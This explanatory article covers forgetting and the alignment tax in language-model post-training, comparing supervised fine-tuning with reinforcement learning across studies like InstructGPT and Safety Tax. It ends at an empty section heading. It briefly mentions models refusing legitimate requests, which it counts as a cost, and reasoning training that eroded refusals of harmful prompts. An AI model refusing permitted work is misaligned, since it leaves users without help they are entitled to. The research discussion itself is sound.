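# Alignment tax and forgetting after supervised fine-tuning, and whether reinforcement learning from the base model avoids them

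## What do supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning do to a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It gets most of its knowledge from a long first stage of training, called pretraining. Shorter stages afterwards teach it to answer questions, refuse some requests or reason at length before answering. These later stages change the same numbers inside the network that hold what it learned earlier, so they can make a model worse at arithmetic or recalling facts even as it gets better at following instructions. Researchers call this loss forgetting. It is one part of the alignment tax, which covers whatever developers give up, in capability or otherwise, to make a model behave as intended.

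After pretraining, language models are mostly trained with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict supplied example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Several research groups have reported that RL causes less forgetting than SFT. Judging that claim requires a careful look at what each method does to the model and which model it starts from.

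### Base models and instruct models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each of its tokens in turn. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, to make the actual next token as probable as possible across a huge collection of documents. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this stage, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective "midtraining" and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text the model can handle.

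A language model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Given a prompt, it continues the text, even if the prompt is a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of asking for the capital of France. A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. An instruct model, which is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, replies that the capital is Paris. The base model may well have learned this fact too, but it doesn't produce it on request, which makes it harder to measure what later training has destroyed.

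The line between base models and instruction-tuned models has become less clear. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and worked reasoning in the midtraining of their base model to prepare it for later stages. The term "base model" is also used loosely. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure how far training moves a model from what they call the base model, but in their language-model experiments that checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) is Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct. "Starting model" is a neutral name for the checkpoint from which an experiment begins.

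### Training on given answers

SFT keeps the loss function of pretraining and changes the data. A loss is a number that training drives down. For a prompt x and a given answer y of T tokens, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, use a loss that amounts to

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \dots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

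Here π with subscript θ is the model with weights θ, and each term on the right corresponds to one token of the answer. The sum is the negative log-likelihood of the answer, and training lowers its average over the dataset. A token to which the model gives probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a token at probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. Improbable tokens therefore add much more to the loss, and an answer in a style unfamiliar to the model contains many of them. The loss normally excludes the prompt's tokens, because the purpose is to produce better responses, not to predict what users will ask.

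Nothing in the formula records whether an answer is any good. Training pushes up every answer in the dataset, so quality control has to happen earlier, when somebody picks the data. Often the writer is another model. Distilled data means example answers or reasoning from another, usually stronger, model, which researchers call the teacher. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, for example, take answers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, throw out the incorrect ones, and train instruct models of 1 to 8 billion weights on the rest. When the goal is a reasoning model, the given answer includes a long run of intermediate steps before the result, and the student learns to imitate all of it. (Distillation also has an older and narrower sense, in which the student matches the teacher's full set of next-token probabilities and not just the text the teacher happened to write.)

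The learning rate and the batch size come up in nearly every experiment on forgetting. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples that contribute to one update. SFT typically uses a learning rate ten to a hundred times smaller than pretraining does. For OLMo 2, Lambert reports a peak of 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT. Any comparison of SFT with RL also compares the settings that the experimenters chose for each.

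### Training on the model's own answers

RL takes the answer from the model itself. Shenfeld and colleagues write the basic form, the policy-gradient loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\; y\sim \pi_\theta}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

E is the average over prompts x from a dataset D and over the answers y that the model writes to them. "Policy" is the RL term for a rule that chooses actions. Here the policy is the language model and an action is a whole answer. The logarithm is the same sum over tokens as in the SFT loss. The new factor A, the advantage, measures how much better this answer scored than other answers to the same prompt. The update makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The score, or reward, can come from a second model trained on human preferences or from a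 mechanical check, such as comparing a final number with the known solution.

SFT trains on answers from a fixed dataset, while RL trains on answers the model has just produced. RL can also make a bad answer less likely, whereas SFT in effect sets the weight A to 1 for every answer. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) makes the same comparison, describing each training method by its data source and a coefficient on its updates, which is always 1 for SFT.

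A training method can have one of these features without the other. Shenfeld and colleagues also test 1–0 Reinforce, in which A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, with new answers sampled as training proceeds. The training data still comes from the model, but training never directly lowers the probability of any answer. Researchers disagree about which feature matters for forgetting, and variants like this one let them test it.

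Text sampled from the current model is on-policy data. Text from any other source, such as a person, a teacher model, or an earlier version of the same model, is off-policy. The distinction is a matter of degree. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches for training, so by the later batches, the model had changed slightly since generating the answers. The algorithm compensates by weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and it clips that ratio to keep each update small. Self-SFT, a procedure from Chen and colleagues, is much further from on-policy. It samples answers from the starting model before training and trains on the correct ones, so the data become more off-policy as the weights change.

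### GRPO on one prompt

Most of the studies that compare forgetting use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model writes several answers to one prompt. GRPO then calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four answers to an arithmetic problem and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The standard deviation is 0.43, using the formula in *MedLoc-R1* (2026), a paper on medical images, which divides by the number of answers. The right answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. In the usual setup, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, so training also makes a sensible step inside a wrong solution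 less likely. With three right answers out of four, each right answer gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73, so an answer is pushed up or down more strongly when its result is rare in the group.

If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the learning signal fades, as *RePO* (2025) points out. This happens on prompts that are too easy or too hard. A model that solves a problem once in ten thousand attempts will almost never get it right in a group of 16, the group size that DeepSeek used. RL of this kind therefore needs a starting model that already succeeds now and then. SFT doesn't, because it can train the student on a teacher's answer that the student would almost never have written. This is a large practical benefit, but it is also the reason to suspect that SFT moves a model far from where it began.

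### Three routes from a base model

The older standard route is SFT followed by RL. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human-written demonstrations, trained a reward model on human preferences, and then used RL to raise the fine-tuned model's scores from that reward model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Later recipes have more stages and far more data. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 Think with SFT, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and then RL.

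SFT on distilled data alone takes less compute than training that includes reinforcement learning. It requires only a set of answers from a good teacher model, with no reward or repeated sampling during training. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models this way, using outputs from its large one.

The remaining route is to apply RL directly to the base model, without SFT first. Many papers call this zero-RL, after DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek skipped SFT because it hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model would explore. Ettinger and colleagues ran a more open version of the experiment, in which they published the base model and its training data and applied RL to it directly. They also built Think and Instruct models from the same base through SFT, DPO and RL. They point out that earlier open work on RL mostly used models with undisclosed pretraining data, which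 may have included the test questions.

Developers do not always keep these methods separate. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models with SFT and a lot of RL, then merge their skills into one student model through on-policy distillation. The student learns from the specialists, as in ordinary distillation, but trains on text it generates itself, as in RL.

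A model's earlier training matters for questions about forgetting, and an instruct model has already had conversational training. All four starting models in the main comparison by Chen and colleagues are instruct models, and so is the language model that Shenfeld and colleagues use. Experiments like these measure the effects of further training on an instruct model, so they do not directly show what RL would do to a base model.

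### Measuring how far a model has moved

Researchers often describe the effect of training by comparing the model's probabilities before and after. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same possible answers,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result because the sum is weighted by P.

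Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, which the starting model gives probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 and the trained model gives 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence from the starting model to the trained model is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The divergence from the trained model to the starting model is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. If training continues until the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the divergences rise to 1.61 and 0.64. If the second answer's probability falls to zero, the first divergence is infinite and the second is 0.69. The divergence from the starting model to the trained model is therefore very sensitive to the loss of anything the starting model used to produce. The divergence in the other direction responds more to new output that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

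Papers label these directions "forward" and "reverse" but define the labels differently, so a reader who assumes one paper's definition while reading another will misunderstand its claims. Shenfeld and colleagues use "forward KL" for the divergence from the starting model to the trained model. Chen and colleagues use it for the divergence from an ideal policy for the new task to the trained model, which doesn't involve the starting model. They have a reason for this usage, since minimizing the SFT loss is mathematically equivalent to minimizing that divergence.

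The standard GRPO objective also uses KL divergence. It subtracts a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the model in training to a fixed reference model, often the starting model, which limits drift. The penalty's coefficient varies widely. It was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose developers also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty did not hold the model near its starting point. Shenfeld and colleagues left the penalty out.

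### Why new training can overwrite old skills

The worry about forgetting is much older than language models. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both trace it to Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen's 1989 chapter *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks*. The chapter describes the "sequential learning problem", in which a neural network that learns one thing and then another can lose the first. The phrase "catastrophic forgetting", now the usual term, was in use by 1999, when Robert French published *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*.

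Forgetting happens because the same weights serve many of a network's skills. A network with two weights, a and b, shows this. It multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, then adds the results. The old task is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), which the weights a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 do perfectly. The new task is to output 1 for the input (1, 0), where the network currently outputs 0.5. Training on the new task alone raises a to 1 but leaves b unchanged, because b multiplies a zero and has no effect on the error. The network now outputs 1.5 for the old input instead of 1.

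The network got worse at the old task because the new data contain no information about it, not because any new example called for a worse answer on it. The network could have solved both tasks with a = 1 and b = 0. But the new task can be solved with any value of b, so training on it doesn't move b to 0, the only value that preserves the old skill. A language model has billions of weights and far more ways to fit a new task, and how much it forgets depends on which of these solutions training reaches.

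## What is the alignment tax?

The phrase "alignment tax" originally described a problem with incentives. If making an AI system do what people intend also makes it weaker, more expensive or slower to release, some developers will skip the work. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. Christiano was discussing AI in general, and a possible tension between a system's being competent and its robustly trying to do what its owner wants. In 2021 and 2022, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI began measuring the tax in language models by comparing benchmark scores with and without alignment.

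### A tax without any training

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with a very mild intervention. Before the user's message, they placed a 4,600-word prompt made up of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They then ran benchmarks with and without the prompt on models of up to 52 billion weights.

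The coding tests used models trained further on Python. The prompt made the smaller models significantly worse at writing functions, but the 13- and 52-billion-weight models got noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered accuracy regardless of model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so a small difference on a benchmark is weak evidence of lost ability.

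Askell and colleagues also trained the prompt's effect into the weights, a technique they call context distillation. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where p₀ is the original model, C is the prompt and X is text from a large corpus. The divergence runs from the original model with the prompt to the new model without it. Training therefore teaches the new model to behave as if the prompt were always there. This too cost a little on Lambada.

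The small models that scored worse with the prompt had not forgotten anything, because their weights hadn't changed. Removing the prompt restores their original scores. Askell and colleagues presumed that the prompt had confused the models. They also warned that stronger interventions might reduce performance more than prompting did.

### The benchmarks that fell after RL

OpenAI found larger losses a few months later, when it trained InstructGPT from GPT-3, a base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* includes scores for the 175-billion-weight models. OpenAI used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an RL algorithm older than GRPO. The prompts contained solved examples in the few-shot rows below and none in the zero-shot row.

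| Test | GPT-3 (base) | SFT | RL | RL with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension, few-shot (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reasoning over a passage, few-shot (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, few-shot (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a continuation, few-shot (%) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| DROP, zero-shot (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

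F1 and BLEU measure overlap with reference answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Although some scores fell, the few-shot score on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, rose from 61.4% for GPT-3 to 71.1% after RL.

In the best-known early measurement of the alignment tax, the model whose training included RL lost far more performance on reading comprehension and translation than the model trained only with SFT. This is some evidence against the later idea that RL protects old skills.

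The table can't isolate the effect of RL, though. Its SFT model was trained for 16 passes over the demonstrations, but OpenAI started RL from a separate model, trained for two passes with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The RL column therefore reflects both that lighter round of SFT and the RL that followed.

This experiment also differs greatly from the recent ones in which RL forgets less. OpenAI rewarded responses that its model of human preferences scored highly, across about 31,000 different customer prompts, while Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers on one task at a time. OpenAI also measured the loss from a base model. The recent comparisons mostly measure it from an instruct model, so they miss any damage done by the first rounds of alignment. Either difference could matter, but any explanation of why RL forgets less must also fit OpenAI's result, where RL did not forget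 less.

The two DROP rows show a different problem with using a benchmark to measure the tax. The SFT model scored 12 points below GPT-3 without examples in the prompt, but slightly above it with them. It could evidently still do the task, but had stopped reliably giving the expected kind of answer without examples. The RL model stayed more than 7 points behind GPT-3 even with examples, which is better evidence of lost ability, although examples may not recover everything a model can do.

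### Repairing the loss with pretraining text

OpenAI's repair was to keep some pretraining going during RL. It called the result PPO-ptx, and this is the version it normally means by InstructGPT. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

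Here r is the reward for answer y to prompt x. Averaged over the model's own answers, the β term penalizes the KL divergence from the model being trained to the SFT model where RL began. The last term is the pretraining objective on documents z from GPT-3's training data, with weight γ. OpenAI set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8, and used eight pretraining examples for every RL episode.

PPO-ptx brought the SQuADv2 score back to GPT-3's level and raised the HellaSwag score above it, but translation and DROP scores recovered only partly. The contractors who rated the outputs liked models trained with PPO-ptx about as much as those trained with PPO alone.

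OpenAI also tested a stronger KL penalty, which holds the model closer to its starting point, on a 1.3-billion-weight model with GPT-3 as the reference. Even at β = 2, a hundred times the default, performance on SQuADv2 and DROP did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. One likely reason is that the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the RL prompts. OpenAI's dataset was over 96% English, so the penalty probably did little to preserve the model's French. Pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 could do. Training on it is like continuing to show the two-weight network from the previous section the old input while it learns the new one.

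Even with PPO-ptx, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below them when OpenAI doubled the length of training.

### Large models that gained

Anthropic reported almost the opposite result within weeks. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models from 13 million to 52 billion weights with PPO, using a reward model based on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They skipped SFT on demonstrations and started from base models that had undergone context distillation, which they describe as much more like prompting than like a supervised stage.

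Bai and colleagues found "severe" alignment taxes in the small models across a wide range of tests. The 13- and 52-billion-weight models did better than their base models on zero-shot tests and about the same on few-shot ones. Bai and colleagues called these gains alignment bonuses. The one exception among the benchmarks for large models was TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge.

OpenAI used SFT and found an alignment tax, while Anthropic skipped SFT and found none. But OpenAI's own scores are evidence against blaming SFT, because its SFT model lost less than its RL model on most of the tests where scores fell. The two groups also used different tests. Bai and colleagues' main suite had no translation and neither of the reading-comprehension tests on which InstructGPT lost most. Both groups used HellaSwag, and their results on it conflict. OpenAI's largest model scored lower after plain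 RL, while Anthropic's scored higher.

Much of the bonus was probably elicitation, which means getting a model to show knowledge it already has. The gain appeared when the prompt had no examples and vanished when it had some, as one would expect if the base model could already do the tasks but needed to be shown what was wanted. The coding results also suggest elicitation. Bai and colleagues took models already fine-tuned on Python, applied the same RL with almost no code in it, and found that the large ones wrote correct functions more often. Prompting the code model with a couple of examples, without the RL, worked slightly better.

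A bonus of this kind can hide a loss. If a model forgets some facts but answers more cooperatively, its score may stay the same, and the average over several benchmarks would show no tax.

Bai and colleagues offer two explanations for why size mattered. Larger models seem less prone to catastrophic forgetting. Nearly all of the human preference data also came from conversations with 52-billion-weight models, so the reward model may have scored small models' unfamiliar output inaccurately. They warned that alignment research on small models alone could be misleading. This matters for current experiments, which often use models of 1 to 8 billion weights. But we can't assume the 2022 threshold still applies, because small models now learn far more in pretraining. Anthropic's models were pretrained on 400 billion tokens, and Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion.

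### Wide tax, narrow tax and forgetting

By January 2023 the term had several meanings, which Jan Leike, who had co-led the InstructGPT team, separated in a blog post, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Leike defines an alignment tax as any additional cost of aligning a system, and divides it into lost performance, development costs, and time before release. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* page defines it similarly broadly, as developer time, extra compute or decreased performance.

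InstructGPT's wide tax was modest in compute. The final training run for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Leike's rough guess is that total development costs, including staff and human feedback, were 5–20% of GPT-3's. The work took about nine months, and Leike estimated that repeating it would take about three.

The narrow tax is lost capability alone, and it is what most machine-learning papers now mean. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, write it as a formula for the case of safety training and reasoning:

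$$\mathcal{T}_r = \max\big(0,\; J_r(\theta_0) - J_r(\theta)\big)$$

J_r is the model's average score on harmless reasoning problems, θ₀ is its weights before safety training, and θ is its weights after. If the average score rises after training, the formula gives a tax of zero. Because J_r is an average, the tax can also be zero when a gain in mathematics offsets a loss in coding.

Forgetting would have the same formula with any kind of training in place of safety training. The word carries no assumption about why anyone trained the model. The two ideas overlap in cases like InstructGPT's fall on SQuADv2, and come apart in others:

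- A company fine-tunes an instruct model on code, and afterwards the model refuses fewer dangerous requests. The model has forgotten something it used to do. There is no alignment tax, because the company was not trying to align it. If anything, the training for capability has cost some alignment.
- A model declines to answer a harmful question that it could answer before. A benchmark that counts refusals as errors will show a lower score, but the model may still hold the knowledge. Its developer wanted the refusal, so it is hard to call it a cost. Refusing a legitimate request is a cost, and Leike counts it as a performance tax even if the model's abilities are intact.
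- A long prompt makes a small model worse at coding, as Askell and colleagues found. This is a narrow tax without forgetting.
- Mixing pretraining text into RL roughly doubled training time in OpenAI's setup. That is part of the wide tax only, and OpenAI accepted it in order to lower the narrow one.

Leike also suggests a way to compare lost performance with the other parts of the tax, which is to measure how much extra computation the aligned model needs at the time of use to get back to its old score. If it has to write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch easily. For AI systems that do alignment research, which don't compete for customers, a tax of ten or even a hundred times the original computation might be acceptable.

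### Safety training on reasoning models

Models that reason at length before answering renewed attention to the narrow tax in 2025. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of safety training after reasoning training, following the order used for DeepSeek-R1.

Huang and colleagues started with existing reasoning models, mainly s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight Qwen instruct model that had been further trained by SFT on worked reasoning. (They call the Qwen instruct model the base model.) They then trained these reasoning models by SFT on 1,000 safety examples for five passes, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵.

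They made two versions with different safety data. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a refusal, always preceded by the same short reasoning, "I should not answer this question!" SafeChain, a dataset from earlier work, has long and varied reasoning before the answer, written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, as judged by an automatic moderation model.

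| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen instruct model | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B + DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B + SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

AIME and MATH500 are mathematics tests, and GPQA consists of very hard science questions. The first two rows show a real case of the problem in the coding example above. Training for reasoning raised average accuracy by almost 23 points and more than tripled the rate of harmful answers, so the model had lost much of its tendency to refuse. Further training on the DirectRefusal safety dataset nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered accuracy by 31 points, leaving the model worse at reasoning than the Qwen model before any reasoning training.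 Using the SafeChain safety dataset instead lowered accuracy by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers.

The large loss from DirectRefusal may have occurred because the model learned to think briefly about everything, since all the new examples had one sentence of reasoning, rather than because it forgot its mathematics. Huang and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations. The evidence of a loss from SafeChain is weaker than the averages suggest, because AIME has only 30 problems and the 10-point drop there amounts to three of them. The drop on MATH500, from 91.6% to 87.4%, is about 21 problems out of 500.

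Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same Qwen model, measuring accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points, but SafeChain's effects were less consistent. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model lost only 1 point of accuracy, and its harmful score fell from 50.7 to 42.1. LIMO-32B lost 8 points and became no safer, with its harmful score going from 29.5 to 30.5, which doesn't fit a simple exchange of accuracy for safety. Huang and colleagues conjecture that the DeepSeek model lost so little because SafeChain's text came from a closely related model and so resembled its own output. Much of the later argument about on-policy data relies on the same idea.

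Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limit of their experiment that they used SFT, whereas DeepSeek used RL in its final alignment stage. Their results show that SFT on a small, narrow safety dataset, at one learning rate that is high for SFT, can badly damage a reasoning model. The results don't show that safety training by RL would do the same.

Sun and colleagues studied the safety tax in RL. They still treat it as an unsolved weakness of existing methods, and add that safety training can also make models refuse too many harmless requests. Their analysis considers a training step that combines a safety update with a reasoning update. Compared with the reasoning update alone, the change in reasoning performance depends, to a first approximation, on the inner product of the two gradients, the directions in which each goal would move the weights. If these directions are broadly compatible,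 adding the safety update does not hurt reasoning at that step, but if they conflict, it reduces reasoning performance in proportion to the conflict and the learning rate. On this account, the trade-off between safety and reasoning is not fixed but depends on the data and the model.

Sun and colleagues report that their method, which uses GRPO and corrects for such conflicts, made models of 1.5 to 671 billion weights safer without harming their general reasoning. This is a much better result than Huang and colleagues got with SFT. It is weaker evidence about RL alone, because the method also starts with a round of SFT on safety examples and includes reasoning problems throughout training. Sun and colleagues built their correction into the RL stage, so they evidently did not expect RL to avoid the tax without it.

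## How much do released models lose, and is it really gone?

When Meta turned its base model Llama 3.1 8B into an instruct model, the average score on a large collection of tests barely moved, but more than a fifth of the answers changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, estimate that 10.8% of the questions went from right to wrong and 11.4% from wrong to right. These gains and losses cancel out in the average, but for a user, learning a fact about chemistry doesn't make up for losing one about history. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, object that the usual measures of forgetting in machine learning also let gains offset losses.

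### Counting the questions that flip

Harmon and colleagues compare each trained model with its starting model, question by question. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that the starting model got right and the trained model gets wrong, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. The change in average accuracy is backward transfer minus forgetting.

Most of the tests are multiple-choice, where guessing also produces flips. A model that guessed right before training may guess wrong afterwards without having lost anything. To correct for this, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows the answer or picks at random among k options. Every k guesses then contain, on average, one lucky guess and k − 1 wrong ones, so a model with accuracy a got (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. The share of questions that flip from right to wrong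 by chance is then

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\times(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

They subtract this from the raw count and replace any negative result with zero.

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and all the flips go from right to wrong, so that raw forgetting is 10 points. The starting model got 20% of the questions wrong, which implies that it guessed another 0.20/3, or 6.7%, correctly. The trained model gets 30% wrong. Multiplying 0.067 by 0.30 gives 0.02, so chance accounts for 2 of the 10 points and leaves 8. (Harmon and colleagues use this example too but put the remainder at about 6, which doesn't follow from their formula.)

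The correction may well be too small, because it treats a lucky guess before training and a wrong answer afterwards as independent. In practice, the model is more likely to miss a question after training if it didn't know the answer before. For example, a model that training doesn't change at all might score 80% both times. Under the guessing assumption, it doesn't know 26.7% of the answers, and if it guesses afresh each time, 5% of all questions will flip from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 1.3 points, so the other 3.7 get counted as forgetting.

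Real models seem to guess more consistently than this. Intellect-2, trained by applying RL to the reasoning model QwQ-32B, shows 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the training hardly changed the model, in which case these figures give a rough idea of the noise. They also recounted flips using only questions on which repeated runs of the same model agreed, and the results correlated closely with the corrected figures.

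### Losses at each stage of training

Harmon and colleagues applied this method to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sub-benchmarks. They gave base models a few solved examples to show the answer format, and told instruct models to reason step by step. The table shows their totals as percentages of all questions, corrected for guessing on multiple-choice tests. They class forgetting below 10% as low, 10–20% as moderate and above 20% as high.

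| Starting model | Further training | Resulting models | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B to 32B | 6.4–8.0 | 4.2–6.2 |
| Base | More pretraining, on mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Base | Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5-Instruct, 3B to 32B | 6.7–8.5 | 8.2–11.0 |
| Base | Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
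| Base | Reasoning | QwQ-32B and three DeepSeek-R1 distilled models | 5.4–9.3 | 10.0–15.4 |
| Base | Mathematical reasoning | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B | 21.4 | 6.7 |
| Base | Mathematical reasoning | OpenMath2, 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 |
| Instruct | Reasoning, small datasets | s1.1 and LIMO, 7B to 32B | 2.6–7.7 | 5.8–9.1 |
| Instruct | Reasoning, large mixed datasets | OpenThinker, three versions | 2.9–12.6 | 5.3–9.7 |
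| Instruct | Reasoning about code | Nemotron, 7B and 14B | 14.9–17.7 | 5.8–6.7 |

(Harmon and colleagues list OpenMath2 among the models trained from an instruct model, but their figures for its starting model match the Llama base model.)

The largest losses came from training on mathematics or code alone. Most of the broader recipes caused losses of less than 10% and produced more gains than losses. Small reasoning datasets did little damage, which makes sense because a few passes over little data don't change a model much.

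A model's behavior can get worse even when these figures are low. Harmon and colleagues measured only 4.5% forgetting on safety and truthfulness questions in s1.1-32B, but Huang and colleagues found that reasoning training had more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers in their tests. Harmon's safety tests are multiple-choice questions about morality, truth and risk, which a model can keep answering correctly after it has stopped refusing dangerous requests.

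Larger models forget less, and the gap is wider when measured as a share of what each model could answer before. Instruction tuning caused the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model to forget the answers to 8.5% of the questions, and the 32-billion-weight model 6.7%. Harmon and colleagues estimate that the smaller model could answer about 50% of the questions before tuning, compared with 72% for the larger one. The smaller model therefore lost about 17% of the answers it started with, and the larger one about 9%.

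Harmon and colleagues report the worst losses in two categories, Culture and Knowledge. After instruction tuning, the 32-billion-weight Qwen model lost about 15% in each, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 25% in Culture. Neither category improved steadily with size in the Qwen models. The labels are misleading, though, because "Culture" consists of two tasks, judging statements about sports and recommending movies, and "Knowledge" includes counting objects and answering questions about a passage as well as general facts. Exam questions in history, law, medicine and physics are in other categories, where the same Qwen model lost only 4–5%, so the results don't show that factual knowledge in general suffers most.

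### SFT, RL and merging in released models

Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference in forgetting between reasoning models trained with SFT and those trained with RL. This is weak evidence that the methods are equally harmful, because the study includes few RL models, and those models differ in their starting models, data and amount of training. Intellect-2 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct were both trained with RL, but forgetting was 1.3% for the first and 21.4% for the second. With so much variation from other causes, even a large effect of the training method could go unnoticed. The reasoning models built from base models also don't show what RL alone does to a base model, because their training generally included SFT.

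The study also tested whether losses could be undone by merging, which means taking a weighted average of a model's weights before and after training. Earlier research had found that merging reduced the alignment tax, but it helped only one of the three models that Harmon and colleagues tried. That model, OpenThinker-7B, improved slightly overall but still forgot some answers. OpenThinker3-7B, merged with its starting model, often repeated words or phrases without ever answering. A merge of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with the general base model did worse than either model alone.

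A likely reason is how far training had moved the weights. Training changed them by 1.8% of their original size for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for the coder. An average of two distant sets of weights need not behave like either of them. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and Harmon and colleagues merged only two checkpoints at a time, while earlier projects often merged eight or more. Larger weight changes also didn't always mean more forgetting. OpenThinker forgot 12.6% and OpenThinker3 only 8.4%, though both started from the same Qwen instruct model.

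### Grammar in 101 languages

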